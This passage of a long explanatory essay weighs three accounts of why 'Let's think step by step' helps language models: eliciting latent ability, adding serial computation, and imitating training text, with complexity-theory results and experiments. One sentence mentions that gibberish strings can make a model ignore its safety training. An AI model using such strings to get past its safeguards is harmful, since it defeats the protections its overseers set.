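Branwen compared this to an IQ test. A high score is hard to get by accident, but a child who is frightened, bored or angry with the psychologist can easily get a low one. A competent psychologist builds trust first and would not treat a hostile child's score as meaningful. Branwen argued that anyone who reports that GPT-3 can't do something should likewise first have tried several prompts and settings and looked at where the answers go wrong. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, for instance, had used AI Dungeon to collect questions that GPT-3 got wrong. When Douglas Summers-Stay put these questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them.

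The rule works best for long tests with open answers, since a model can easily get a single yes-or-no question right by luck. If many sensible prompts fail, the ability is more likely to be missing, though this is never certain. Branwen also reasoned this way about a test of parity (whether a count is odd or even). GPT-3 gave the two possible answers almost exactly equal probability however many examples the prompt contained, and Branwen concluded that the model was learning nothing from the examples.

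Kojima and colleagues drew a more ambitious conclusion, that their results hinted at "untapped and understudied fundamental zero-shot capabilities". They had two good reasons. The prompt contained no solved problems for the model to learn from, and the same sentence helped with arithmetic, dates and letter puzzles, so it couldn't be a hint tailored to one kind of problem. They urged researchers to explore the knowledge already in models before building training sets or writing exemplars. But they also suggested that simple prompts might bring out "broad cognitive capabilities", which goes well beyond their evidence, since the sentence did not improve scores on common-sense questions.

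Wei and colleagues were less committed than their title suggests to the view that the ability was already in the model. They wrote that chain-of-thought prompting "elicits" reasoning, but also that they aimed to "endow" models with the ability to write a chain of thought, and that models can learn from a few examples.

### Three meanings of "latent"

Researchers often call an ability of this kind latent. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, made an early attempt to define this, counting a model as capable of a task if someone can get it to perform the task by prompt engineering, by fine-tuning on much less data than its original training used, or by another technique that draws on latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities". The last condition is circular because it assumes that one can already tell latent capabilities from new ones.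 It is clearer to ask what a tester would have to do to see the ability, and there are three answers.

The tester may only need to find the right prompt. Codex, for example, wrote worse code when the prompt contained code with subtle bugs than when it contained correct code, so it could write better code than the buggy prompt led it to write.

The tester may instead keep the ordinary prompt and sample many answers. If correct solutions appear regularly among them, the model can already produce them but usually doesn't. Pass@k is then much higher than pass@1.

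The tester may also have to train the model a little. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap between a base model's score and its score after full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands can close 95%. It seems unlikely that so few parameters could hold a whole new skill.

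The 2022 experiments showed only that the right prompt can elicit the ability. Kojima and colleagues used greedy decoding, so they saw only one answer to each question and could not tell whether the less probable answers to the plain question included correct solutions. Wang and colleagues sampled many answers, but with prompts that already asked for steps. None of these groups trained the models.

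Whether an ability counts as latent depends on the definition. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (changing a model's internal signals as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. If no prompt brings out an ability but training 50 parameters does, it would count as absent by this definition and latent by the one in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*.

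Donoway and colleagues point out that a latent ability and an absent one can produce the same score before training. To tell them apart, they propose measuring how much usable information a model absorbs from its training examples:

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L).

Excess description length (EDL) measures how much information a model absorbs in training by adding up ℓᵢ − L over the training examples. Here ℓᵢ is the surprisal of the i-th correct answer before the model trains on it, and L is the average surprisal of new answers after training. A correct answer has a surprisal of 5 bits if the model gives it a probability of 1/32, and 1 bit if the probability is 1/2. Suppose surprisal is 5 bits for each of the first three examples and 1 bit from then on. The model has absorbed 3 × (5 − 1) = 12 bits, which is small enough to suggest that the ability was latent. If surprisal stayed at 5 bits for 1,000 examples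 before falling to 1, the total would be 4,000 bits, which looks more like teaching. EDL depends on the training method, so values can be compared fairly only when the method is the same.

### How much a sentence can carry

An early objection to the location view was that the human supplies the reasoning through the prompt. In 2020 a commenter on Robertson's LessWrong post predicted that people would mostly share examples in which it was hard to tell how much the human had contributed this way. The criticism is fair for many AI Dungeon transcripts, but it is much weaker when the human adds only a fixed sentence, because a rough calculation shows how little information the sentence can contain.

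Kojima and colleagues compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, and "Let's think step by step" came out best. Choosing one phrase out of 16 conveys log₂ 16 = 4 bits. MultiArith has 600 problems, and the sentence raised the score by 61 percentage points, or 366 problems. If each answer could equally well be any of 100 numbers, listing the answers to those 366 problems would take

366 × log₂ 100 ≈ 2,400 bits,

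about 600 times as much as the choice of phrase conveys. Even at one bit per problem, it would take 366 bits.

The 16 phrases might themselves have been selected in a much longer search. Suppose someone had tried every possible string of seven tokens, the length of the winning sentence with its full stop. GPT-3 has about 50,000 different tokens, so the choice would convey 7 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 109 bits, still less than a third of 366.

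There is also a standard theorem about how far picking the best prompt can inflate a score. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, use it to study prompts for image classification, but it applies equally well here. If someone chooses from N prompts using n test problems, then with probability at least 1 − δ

accuracy on new problems ≥ measured accuracy − √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

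For 16 phrases, 600 problems and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the square root is about 0.07, so the sentence should solve at least 71% of new problems of the same kind. If the search had covered every string of seven tokens, the square root would be about 0.26, and the guaranteed accuracy would still be 53%, three times the score for direct answers. The theorem assumes that the test problems are an independent random sample, which is only roughly true of a collection of school problems.

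The prompting sentence conveys a method but not the answers, and the method is useful only to a model that can carry out the steps. Wei and colleagues found that small models given exemplars with reasoning wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with standard prompting. If the human's contribution were enough, those models should have improved too. Exemplars do contain more human work than a single sentence, since eight written solutions show how to turn a story into a calculation.

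### Why the search needs a limit

The location view also faces the opposite problem, because "already in the model" may be true of everything. According to *Taming AI Bots* (2023), a well-trained language model can produce any meaningful sentence with a probability above zero. But a program that picks random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 has a better than 99% chance of getting a sum right at least once in 5,000 tries, and nobody would say that it can do arithmetic.

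Placing no limits on the prompt causes the same problem. For *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), researchers searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a model predict the correct next token in passages from Wikipedia, and they found one more than 97% of the time. Prompts of four tokens or fewer could make some of the least likely next tokens the most likely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a ten-token prompt can carry about 156 bits, while specifying a single token takes only about 16. Someone who knows the answers and can write a new prompt for each question could therefore make a model appear to have almost any ability.

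The claim becomes substantive once the search for a prompt is limited. *Taming AI Bots* suggests limiting it to about one working day for a prompt engineer, and asks whether the model then reaches the intended meaning almost every time. *The Master Key Hypothesis* requires the model's average score over a range of questions and prompts to be well above a baseline, and to stay there when the wording changes slightly. For step-by-step prompting, the important restrictions are that the same prompt must be used for every question and that nobody uses the correct answers to choose among the model's attempts.

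Kojima and colleagues used the same sentence for all 600 problems and took one answer to each. The wording mattered, since the nine phrases that encouraged reasoning scored from 45.7% to 78.7%. But even the lowest score was more than twice the 17.7% for a direct answer.

The same scores would be uninformative if the prompt had been chosen from a much larger set. If someone could use the 600 MultiArith problems to pick the best of all possible 80-token prompts, the theorem would allow the score to be inflated by as much as 85 percentage points. Even a perfect score might then mean only that the prompt fitted those particular problems. Testing the chosen prompt on other problems can check for this, and the sentence that did best on MultiArith also helped on GSM8K.

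## The view that written steps add computation

On the location view, the prompt finds an ability that the model already has, and the chain of thought shows that ability in use. On the computation view, writing the chain performs part of the computation. The model has to produce an immediate answer in one forward pass, while written steps let it store results in the text and build on them. The ability then belongs to the model together with its text, just as many people can multiply three-digit numbers on paper but not in their heads. "Let's think step by step" did not improve text-davinci-002's ability to answer immediately, and the model would still score 17.7% on MultiArith with the direct prompt.

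Reynolds and McDonell argued in February 2021 that written steps add computation, in the same work where they argued for the location view. If a question forces the model to give its verdict in the first token, they wrote, all the computation has to fit into a single pass, and some tasks may be too hard for one pass but manageable in parts. A person taking a closed-ended test can rephrase the question, rule out options or use scratch paper before answering. They suspected that the lack of any such space partly explained why GPT-3 produced such knowledgeable open-ended text but scored barely above chance on some sections of a large multiple-choice exam. Other researchers had designed special networks to reason in sequence, and Reynolds and McDonell wanted the same effect from a prompt alone. They considered the two views compatible, since GPT-3 could still need the text as working memory to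 carry out a procedure it had already learned.

### A ball under five cups

The coin problem that Kojima and colleagues used has a shortcut, although it looks like a task that needs steps. Whether the coin ends up heads depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, so a model can process all the flips at once and count them instead of following them in order.

Tracking a ball under one of five cups is harder. Suppose "swap" exchanges the cups in places 1 and 2, and "shift" moves every cup one place to the right, with the last cup going to the front. The ball starts in place 1, and the moves are swap, shift, shift, swap, shift. The ball goes to place 2, then 3, then 4, stays at 4 during the second swap, and ends at 5. If the same five moves come in the order swap, swap, shift, shift, shift, it ends at 4, so counting the moves is not enough to find the ball.

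A model that writes its steps would write 2, 3, 4, 4, 5. It needs only the previous number and the next move to produce each number, so it has just ten combinations of place and move to learn. If there were a thousand moves, the model would write a thousand steps, and each would be as easy as the first.

A model that answers at once has to do all of this inside its layers. If it handled one move per layer, GPT-3, which has 96 layers, could handle only 96 moves. It could handle more by combining neighbouring moves. Each pair of moves amounts to a single rearrangement of the cups, and the model can work out all the pairs at the same time, then combine the pairs into fours, and so on. Eight moves take three rounds and 1,024 moves take ten. The number of rounds still grows slowly with the number of moves, while the number of layers stays the same. Each round is also harder to learn than a written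 step, since five cups can be in 120 different orders and there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 ways to combine two rearrangements.

A model can't keep updating a running result internally indefinitely as it moves along the text, because results only move up through its layers. At each position, a layer can read what the layer below it computed at earlier positions, but a result from the top layer can't re-enter at the bottom unless the model writes it as a token. Li, Liu and colleagues point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that writing a token resets the depth of that result to zero. They use this to explain why replacing the steps with a row of dots did not help in an experiment by Wei and colleagues.

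### Circuits and complexity classes

GPT-3 and the other models discussed here are transformers, a type of neural network. Theorists study what a transformer can compute by comparing it to a circuit. A circuit is made of gates that each take in some bits (0s and 1s) and output one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is how many must run one after another. Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by the resources they need as the length of the input, n, grows.

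| Class | What it allows |
|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT gates that can take any number of inputs |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 |
| NC¹ | Circuits whose gates take at most two inputs and whose depth grows like log n |
| L | Programs whose working memory grows like log n |
| P | Programs whose running time grows no faster than a power of n, such as n² or n³ |
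| P/poly | Circuits of any depth |

In all four circuit classes, the number of gates can grow no faster than a power of n. Each class in the table includes the ones above it. AC⁰ is known to be smaller than TC⁰ because TC⁰ circuits can solve the coin problem, which is to tell whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s, and AC⁰ circuits can't do this for long strings. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is also smaller than NC¹. David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking rearrangements of five objects, as in the cups problem, is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ circuits could do it for every number of moves, the two classes would be the same.

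### What the theorems show

In earlier work, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal had shown that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰, as long as the numbers inside it have no more than about log n bits. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) asked how this changes when the model first writes t tokens. They compared it to a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and proved that

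TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n).

How much computation the written steps add depends on how many there are. CoT(t) is the set of problems a transformer can solve with t written tokens. Those tokens are enough to imitate t steps of a Turing machine, and a machine with memory of about t + log n, where n is the input length, could do anything the transformer does.

| Tokens written first | What the transformer can solve | Example |
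|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ | The coin |
| About log n | At most L | No known problem that so few steps bring within reach |
| About n | At least everything a finite-state machine can do | The cups |
| About n² | At least everything a Turing machine can do in n² steps | Finding whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Any power of n | Exactly P | Systems of linear equations |

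A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number of states, like the five places of the ball. In the proof, the transformer writes the current state as a token, counts the tokens it has written so far and looks up the input symbol with the same number. To imitate a Turing machine, it writes down each change to the tape and reconstructs the tape from those changes when it needs to read it.

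The proofs of what the steps make possible assume a slightly idealised transformer. Its attention, the part that reads earlier positions, gives equal weight to some positions and none to the rest, and a position can't attend to itself. The network also rescales its internal numbers slightly more flexibly than usual. The upper limits don't depend on these assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal add that it would probably be impractical to run a large model for a number of steps that grows like a high power of n.

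Li and colleagues assume that the values inside the model are stored in a fixed number of bits and that the model rounds after every addition, as real hardware does. Under these conditions, a transformer that answers at once is limited to AC⁰, so it can't solve even the coin problem once the list of flips is long enough. With T written steps, it can imitate any circuit of T gates by writing the output of one gate per token. This construction allows a different model for each input length n. A chain of about log n steps adds nothing beyond AC⁰, because a shallow circuit can check all the possible chains in parallel. Ten steps with two options each, for example, give only 1,024 chains.

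Feng, Zhang and colleagues chose problems closer to school mathematics for *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023). They studied arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, using remainders after division by a prime number so that the numbers stay small. With the prime 11, a chain of thought for 2 × (3 + 4) − 1 would be

2 × (3 + 4) − 1 = 2 × 7 − 1 = 3 − 1 = 2,

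because 14 leaves a remainder of 3. Each step carries out one operation and copies the rest. They proved that if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth can answer such problems directly at every length, unless its width grows faster than any power of n. If it writes the steps, a transformer with five layers and a fixed width can evaluate expressions of any length, and one with four layers can solve the equations. The obstacle to a direct answer is how much of the work has to happen in order, and not the total amount of it.

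### The unproved assumption in late 2026

Feng and colleagues' impossibility result and Merrill and Sabharwal's conclusion about the cups both depend on TC⁰ being smaller than NC¹. This was still a conjecture in late 2026, although AI systems had settled many other questions in complexity theory that autumn. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results up to 7 October, includes a proof that randomness adds nothing to programs in L, but no proof that TC⁰ differs from NC¹ or L from P. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP and VNP differ, but these classes concern circuits that add and multiply numbers rather than circuits that work on bits. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

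Widely used conjectures of this kind can also turn out to be false. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts that researchers had studied the hypothesis because so many other hardness results followed from it. If TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be equal, there would be no proof that a fixed-depth transformer needs steps to track the cups. One result by Li and colleagues would still hold, because it relies only on the proven limits of AC⁰. They showed that a model with fixed-precision numbers can solve the coin problem at every length with steps but not without them.

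### From possible weights to trained models

These theorems all describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. For any fixed number of layers, a direct answer becomes impossible at some input length, but the theorems don't give that length, and it may be far longer than any real prompt. GPT-3 had 96 layers and could process 2,048 tokens at once. Even if every token were a move of the cups, combining the moves in pairs would take only 11 rounds. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, and problems such as 9 × (7 + 5), of which GPT-3 got only 21.3% right, take two operations. The theorems don't rule out a model of GPT-3's size answering all of these problems directly.

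So the low scores of 2022 for direct answers must be due at least as much to the parameters that training produced as to the limits of the architecture. The theorems do not cover training. They show that some setting of the parameters would work, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that this does not directly imply that a model can learn to use its steps well.

Experiments with small transformers partly fill the gap. Feng and colleagues trained models from scratch on arithmetic, equations and two classic programming exercises, including finding the fewest edits that turn one string into another. Models trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on step-by-step solutions learned all four tasks and also did well on inputs longer than those in their training.

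A model trained on solutions also gets more information about the task, and that information, rather than added depth, could explain its advantage. Li and colleagues tested this by training some models to predict the intermediate results without letting them write any. On a task much like the cups, these models mostly stayed at about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five numbers, and only models that wrote the steps did well. On addition with remainders, which has a shortcut like the coin's, shallow models could succeed without writing as long as the input was not too long. This fits the computation view well, because writing helped most where the theory predicts it should. But Li and colleagues designed the chains by hand and trained the models on large numbers of them, whereas nobody had trained GPT-3 or PaLM to track cups.

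In the large models, the gains follow the complexity classes much less closely. "Let's think step by step" raised text-davinci-002's score on the coin problem by at least 34 percentage points, although that problem has a shortcut and its lists of flips are short. In Akyürek and Akyürek's experiments, a scratchpad did not help Codex add ordinary numbers but helped greatly when the digits were separated by commas. In complexity theory, the sum is equally hard in both formats. But the commas made the input less familiar, so Codex was less likely to have already learned a way of adding such numbers in few passes. These results fit a looser version of the computation view, in which written steps help whenever the model has not learned to do the whole task in the passes available for the answer, whether or not it could have. That version is more plausible but makes weaker predictions, because the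 only way to tell what a model has learned to do in one pass is to test it.

### Errors that multiply

Branwen's calculation in *NN Inner Monologue*, in which n steps of reliability p all succeed with probability pⁿ, needs no theory of circuits. It also shows when it pays to break a problem up. Suppose a model gets a multiplication right 30% of the time when it answers directly, and could split it into three parts. Splitting helps if

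p³ > 0.30,

which means that each part has to succeed only about 67% of the time. That is an easy condition to meet if the parts are simple sums. With worse odds per step, splitting can do harm. At 60% reliability, a five-step chain succeeds only 8% of the time, which may be less often than a direct guess. Branwen suggests that this is one reason why small models gain so little, and it agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that small models did worse with written steps than without. It also helps explain why the benefit seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. As reliability per step rises from 60% to 90% to 99%, success on five steps rises from 8% to 59% to 95%.

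But the formula takes the reliability of each step as given, so it can't explain why a step should be more reliable when the model writes it out than when it does the step internally. On GSM8K, PaLM scored 56.9% with written steps and 17.9% without them. If every problem took five steps, those scores would mean reliabilities of 89% and 71% per step. The fixed-depth argument offers a reason for the difference, since each written step gets its own passes through the network and starts from a result that the model can read.

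The assumption that errors are independent is also clearly wrong for PaLM. If PaLM had the same 57% chance of solving each problem, a vote over many chains would have got nearly all of them right, but the vote reached only 74.4%. PaLM must have got many problems wrong most of the time, probably because it misinterpreted the question or used the wrong plan, and more accuracy at each step does not correct a wrong plan.

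### Why the model has to be asked

If writing steps makes a correct answer so much more likely, it is odd that the models of 2020 to 2022 did not write them by default. Some tests prevented it by demanding the answer at once, but in AI Dungeon GPT-3 could have used the extra passes to work through a multiplication, and it usually gave a wrong number immediately. The theorems don't address why models skipped the steps, and Feng and colleagues explicitly leave aside how a prompt triggers them.

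*NN Inner Monologue* guesses that models such as GPT-3 and PaLM have to use their own output as working memory, because they have no separate memory to work in before they commit to a token, and that people seldom write out their working in the kind of text these models learned from. On this view, a base model is trained to predict what usually comes next, so after a multiplication and an equals sign it predicts a number, whether or not it has had enough passes to find the right one.

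## The view that the prompt calls up a kind of training text

If a base model continues a prompt with whatever text usually follows it, changing the prompt's wording can improve the answer. On the imitation view, "Let's think step by step" works because such wording tends to precede worked solutions in the training text, and the model continues with something that looks like one. Shao and Cheng (2025) state this view most plainly in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, arguing that the phrase primes a model to reproduce the multi-step explanations in its training data, though they ran no experiments to test this.

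An invented example shows how a short phrase could have such a large effect. Suppose that 1 in 50 arithmetic questions in the training text comes with a worked solution and the other 49 come with a bare answer. Suppose also that the phrase opens 1 in 10 worked solutions but only 1 in 10,000 bare answers. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a worked solution after the phrase are

(1/49) × (1/10) ÷ (1/10,000) ≈ 20 to 1.

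A model that matched these frequencies would write out its working 2% of the time without the phrase and about 95% of the time with it.

*NN Inner Monologue* suggests that models skip the steps by default because people seldom write out their working. If so, models should write steps unasked once their training includes enough text that shows the working. By 2023 it was standard to train models on chains of thought written by other models, and reasoning models now write steps by default. But their developers also reward correct answers, so imitation can't fully explain this behavior.

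Kojima and colleagues compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, and the results fit the imitation view well. The single word "First," scored 77.3%, almost as much as the 78.7% for "Let's think step by step". It doesn't ask for anything, but many worked solutions begin with it. "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer" scored 18.7%, about the same as no phrase, so the words "Let's think step by step" don't raise the score regardless of what follows them. That result would also be expected from a model that follows instructions, as text-davinci-002 had learned to do, but the success of "First," is harder to explain that way.

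The model's mistakes also varied with the prompt. Kojima and colleagues read a random selection of its arithmetic solutions. They found that after "Let's think step by step", the model tended to keep writing once it had the right answer, and ended up with a wrong one. Sometimes it only rephrased the question. When the prompt contained worked examples, it tended to fail when a step combined three numbers, as in (3 + 2) × 4.

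### Exemplars from another subject

If a prompt works by calling up a kind of text, exemplars of the wrong kind should help much less. Kojima and colleagues provided a test when they put commonsense exemplars before mathematical problems. Each exemplar ended in a letter, which is the answer format of AQuA but not of MultiArith, where answers are numbers.

| Prompt for text-davinci-002 | AQuA | MultiArith |
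|---|---|---|
| No exemplars, direct answer | 22.4 | 17.7 |
| Commonsense exemplars with steps | 31.9 | 27.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 33.5 | 78.7 |
| Matching exemplars with steps | 39.0 | 88.2 |

The commonsense exemplars gave 57% of the improvement that matching exemplars gave on AQuA, but only 13% on MultiArith. Kojima and colleagues concluded that the format of the answer matters, which fits earlier evidence that models use exemplars mostly to infer a repeated format and much less to infer the task.

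The gains on the two tests are almost the same in percentage points, however, at 9.5 and 9.3. The shares differ mainly because MultiArith had far more room for improvement.

The comparison within MultiArith is more informative. The model did far worse with the commonsense exemplars, which showed it how to reason before answering, than with "Let's think step by step", which gave it no examples. A model that closely imitates its prompt would behave like this. After several short arguments about everyday objects, each ending in an answer letter, it would write another argument of the same kind, and such arguments seldom contain sums. "Let's think step by step" fits many kinds of worked solution, so the question can determine which kind the model writes. Part of the drop may also come from the grading, because the program looked for a number and the exemplars ended in letters.

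### Chaining facts that lie close together

None of this explains why text written like a worked solution should contain the right answer more often. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) ask why reasoning helps even though it adds no new information about the world. They trace the benefit to how training text is organised.

Most documents are about a few closely related things. A Wikipedia page about France names its capital, and the page about Paris describes the city's climate, but the page about France usually doesn't mention the climate of Paris. A model trained on these pages may therefore struggle to say directly what the climate of France's capital is. If it first writes that the capital is Paris and then describes the climate of Paris, each step uses a connection that appeared in its training text.

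In terms of probability, a model that has rarely seen A and C together can still connect them through B:

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A),

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. The formula holds if A gives no further information about C once B is known. Suppose B is true 90% of the time when A is true, and C is true 90% of the time when B is true and 10% of the time when it is false. If A is true, C then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A model that has never seen A and C together has no direct way to learn this figure, and may fall back on how often C is true in general.

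Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for a chain of variables when the training data shows only neighbouring pairs. They assumed a training objective that also pulls the model towards treating all values as equally likely. Under that objective, the model's direct estimate for two distant variables with m possible values is simply 1/m. If it goes through the variables in between, its average estimate is

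λp + (1 − λ)/m,

where p is the true probability and λ lies between 0 and 1. This is always closer to the truth. With p = 0.82, m = 2 and λ = 0.5, the model would estimate 0.66 by steps and 0.5 directly.

They then tested the idea on small transformers in an artificial world:

1. They generated random networks of 100 yes-or-no variables, in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that feed into it, and kept ten networks with strong connections between distant variables.
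2. In each network they chose 25 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not directly linked, and made sure that no training sample contained both members of a pair.
3. They wrote a million samples per network as lines of text such as "X42=1". Each sample covered one variable and its neighbourhood, with about a fifth of the variables left out at random.
4. They trained a model with about 33 million parameters from scratch on the samples from each network.
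5. They gave the model the value of one variable in a separated pair and compared its probability for the other with the true probability.

The model either answered directly or first wrote values for other variables that it chose itself. Writing these values made its estimates significantly more accurate, and about as good as when the researchers picked the ideal variables for it. The benefit disappeared when they made it write irrelevant variables. Writing steps also made little difference for models trained on samples that showed nearly all the variables at once. When the groups of variables shown together in training came from a different network, those variables had little influence on each other, so the models had no reliable relationships to connect in steps. If two variables had appeared together in local training samples, the model could predict one from the other almost perfectly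 without steps.

Training on local text was also more efficient. A model trained on complete samples, including the pairs withheld from the other models, needed more than three times as much training to do as well answering directly as the locally trained model did with steps.

These results give a different reason for the benefit of steps than the computation view does. Irrelevant variables also gave the model extra forward passes, but they didn't help. Relevant steps helped because they made up for a lack of training data connecting the two variables. The results also support a mild form of the imitation view, in which imitating text is a way of reasoning. The training text contained only lists of neighbouring variables, with no worked solutions, and the model's steps were more text of the same kind. Yet these steps led it to correct probabilities for pairs of variables that had never appeared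 together in training.

It is less clear how far this carries over to school arithmetic. Prystawski and colleagues say their findings apply best to prompts without exemplars, and their artificial world is much simpler than ordinary language. Their model's step-by-step estimates were worse than its direct ones when it used only one or two chains, and became better only when the researchers averaged more than three. Kojima and colleagues got large gains from a single chain, perhaps because each step of a sum has one right answer and leaves less to chance.

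### Which documents a model draws on

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of the reasoning steps in the training data of two commercial models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. One prompt asked for (7 − 4) × 7 and added "Think step-by-step." For each of 80 questions, half mathematical and half factual, they estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered the probability of the model's response. Retraining the model without each document would have taken too much computation, so they used an approximation called an influence function.

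For the factual questions, the answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions put to the smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger. For the mathematical questions, the answer appeared there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. The training data did contain many of the intermediate results, but the documents with those results weren't among the most influential.

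The influential documents instead tended to show the method. For questions about the slope of a line through two points, the 100 most influential documents included code or a formula for the slope in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger. Documents that were influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for the others, despite the different numbers. The shared procedure explained most of this overlap, and the shared layout of the steps explained some of it.

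The mild form of the imitation view predicts this result. The models seem to have learned a procedure from examples and applied it to new numbers, which Ruis and colleagues conclude is unlike retrieving an answer. But they examined only a sample of the training data, and the rest could contain more influential documents. They also left out the data from instruction tuning, which may have taught the models how to respond to "Think step-by-step."

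### Steps that need not mean anything

In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) defend a much stronger form of the view. They accept that models do better when they write intermediate tokens first, but deny that those tokens need to be reasoning that a reader could follow. If the steps do make sense, they argue, that may be a "fortuitous coincidence" of similar explanations appearing in the training data. They call on researchers to stop describing such text as reasoning or thinking.

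Kambhampati and colleagues mainly target reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, which sometimes writes "aha" in the middle of a solution. DeepSeek presented this as a sign of insight. Kambhampati's group replies that the only difference between the forward passes before and after the "aha" is one more token in the input. They suggest that the model may be imitating how people customarily write when they solve problems.

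They propose thinking of the steps as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text A such that

P(correct answer | T + A) > P(correct answer | T),

and training teaches the model to produce such text for itself. Nothing in the inequality requires A to be readable. Strings of gibberish can make a model ignore its safety training, so text without meaning to people can clearly change what a model does. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati compares the steps to mumbling to jog one's memory, where it hardly matters what the words are as long as they help to bring something back.

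Their argument about "aha" proves less than it seems to. The inequality doesn't explain why the extra text helps, and one possible reason is that the text contains correct intermediate results. A written subtotal is also just one more token in the input, but in a sum or the problem of the ball under five cups, it can be what the model needs for its next step. The stronger evidence comes from experiments in which models learned from wrong or irrelevant steps and still did well. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) concludes from these that steps need not be meaningful to improve performance.

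Kambhampati also told Quanta Magazine that describing its reasoning step by step should be much harder for a language model than guessing the solution. For many problems, describing the steps is probably easier, since each step can be a familiar sum, while answering directly requires the model to do all the sums at once.

Kambhampati and colleagues claim that users can't rely on the steps, not that the steps are always meaningless. In a study they describe, people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they also saw the model's steps.

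### Problems with no solution to copy

Defenders of the other two views can reply that a model needs more than the right style to answer new problems correctly. The small models that Wei and colleagues tested had picked up the style, since they wrote fluent steps, but they couldn't carry the steps out.

Kojima and colleagues also thought it unlikely that the larger models were just memorising, because the same sentence helped several of them on both arithmetic and other kinds of problem. They acknowledged that little was publicly known about the training data. Their argument is evidence against memorised answers, but the models could still have been imitating methods from their training text, which could apply just as widely.

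By 2026 there were much harder cases. In May a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. No training document could have contained the solution. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model reasons as a human would, and pointed to the chain of thought the company had released. But the released text was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with another model's help, so it is poor evidence of how the original steps led to the proof.

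Kambhampati accepts the result but thinks such models work by "approximate retrieval", somewhere between matching patterns and reasoning. In his view, they stitch together pieces that resemble their training examples, and training on checkable answers makes them better at it. They could produce a new proof this way, since familiar steps can lead to new conclusions, as they did in the artificial networks. But there are vastly more ways to combine familiar steps than there are proofs, and resemblance to past solutions doesn't explain how a model finds a combination that works. Some of that skill probably comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers whether or not they resemble human writing. The proof is therefore a strong objection to a pure imitation account of reasoning models, but a weak objection to the same account of GPT-3 or PaLM, which had no such training in 2022.

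### Whether simulated reasoning counts

Shao and Cheng deny that imitation is "true reasoning", which by their definition involves manipulating abstract symbols, understanding causes, following logic and handling problems with new structures. They argue that a model might add three-digit numbers correctly by copying how people carry digits, but fail with an unfamiliar system of symbols because it can't derive the rules.

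In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (January 2026), the philosopher Hendrik Kempt and the computer scientist Alon Lavie took the opposite side. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity. On that definition, reasoning can be purely a matter of behaviour. A system has reasoned if it imitates the steps of someone thinking through a problem and those steps lead it to a solution it didn't have before. Unlike a simulated storm, which makes nobody wet, a simulated addition of 3 and 6 produces the same result as a real one, 9.

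They point out that people also learn to reason largely by imitation. Children copy others before they understand the principles, and adults use many rules of thumb they couldn't justify. Requiring a full grasp of the principles would rule out much of what people ordinarily call reasoning.

Kempt and Lavie concede that the models lack common sense and experience of the world, and that one wrong step can spoil everything after it. They say simulated reasoning covers only part of what people can do. They also limit their claim to reasoning models, and accept that earlier language models may have been "stochastic parrots", systems that recombine words without understanding them. But their main reason for the distinction is that reasoning models can build on their own output, and GPT-3 already did that when it wrote out a sum in steps. By their own standard, at least some step-by-step answers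 from 2022 should count as simulated reasoning.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "reasoning". Both sides could watch a model carry digits correctly and describe what it did in the same way. But Shao and Cheng also make a testable prediction, that models will do badly on problems whose structure differs from anything in their training. Kempt and Lavie's case depends on a factual assumption, that the written steps lead the model to its answer. If a model would do just as well after writing irrelevant text, it might still be reasoning inside the network, but not by imitating a person who thinks out loud.

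## Whether the words matter or only the extra text

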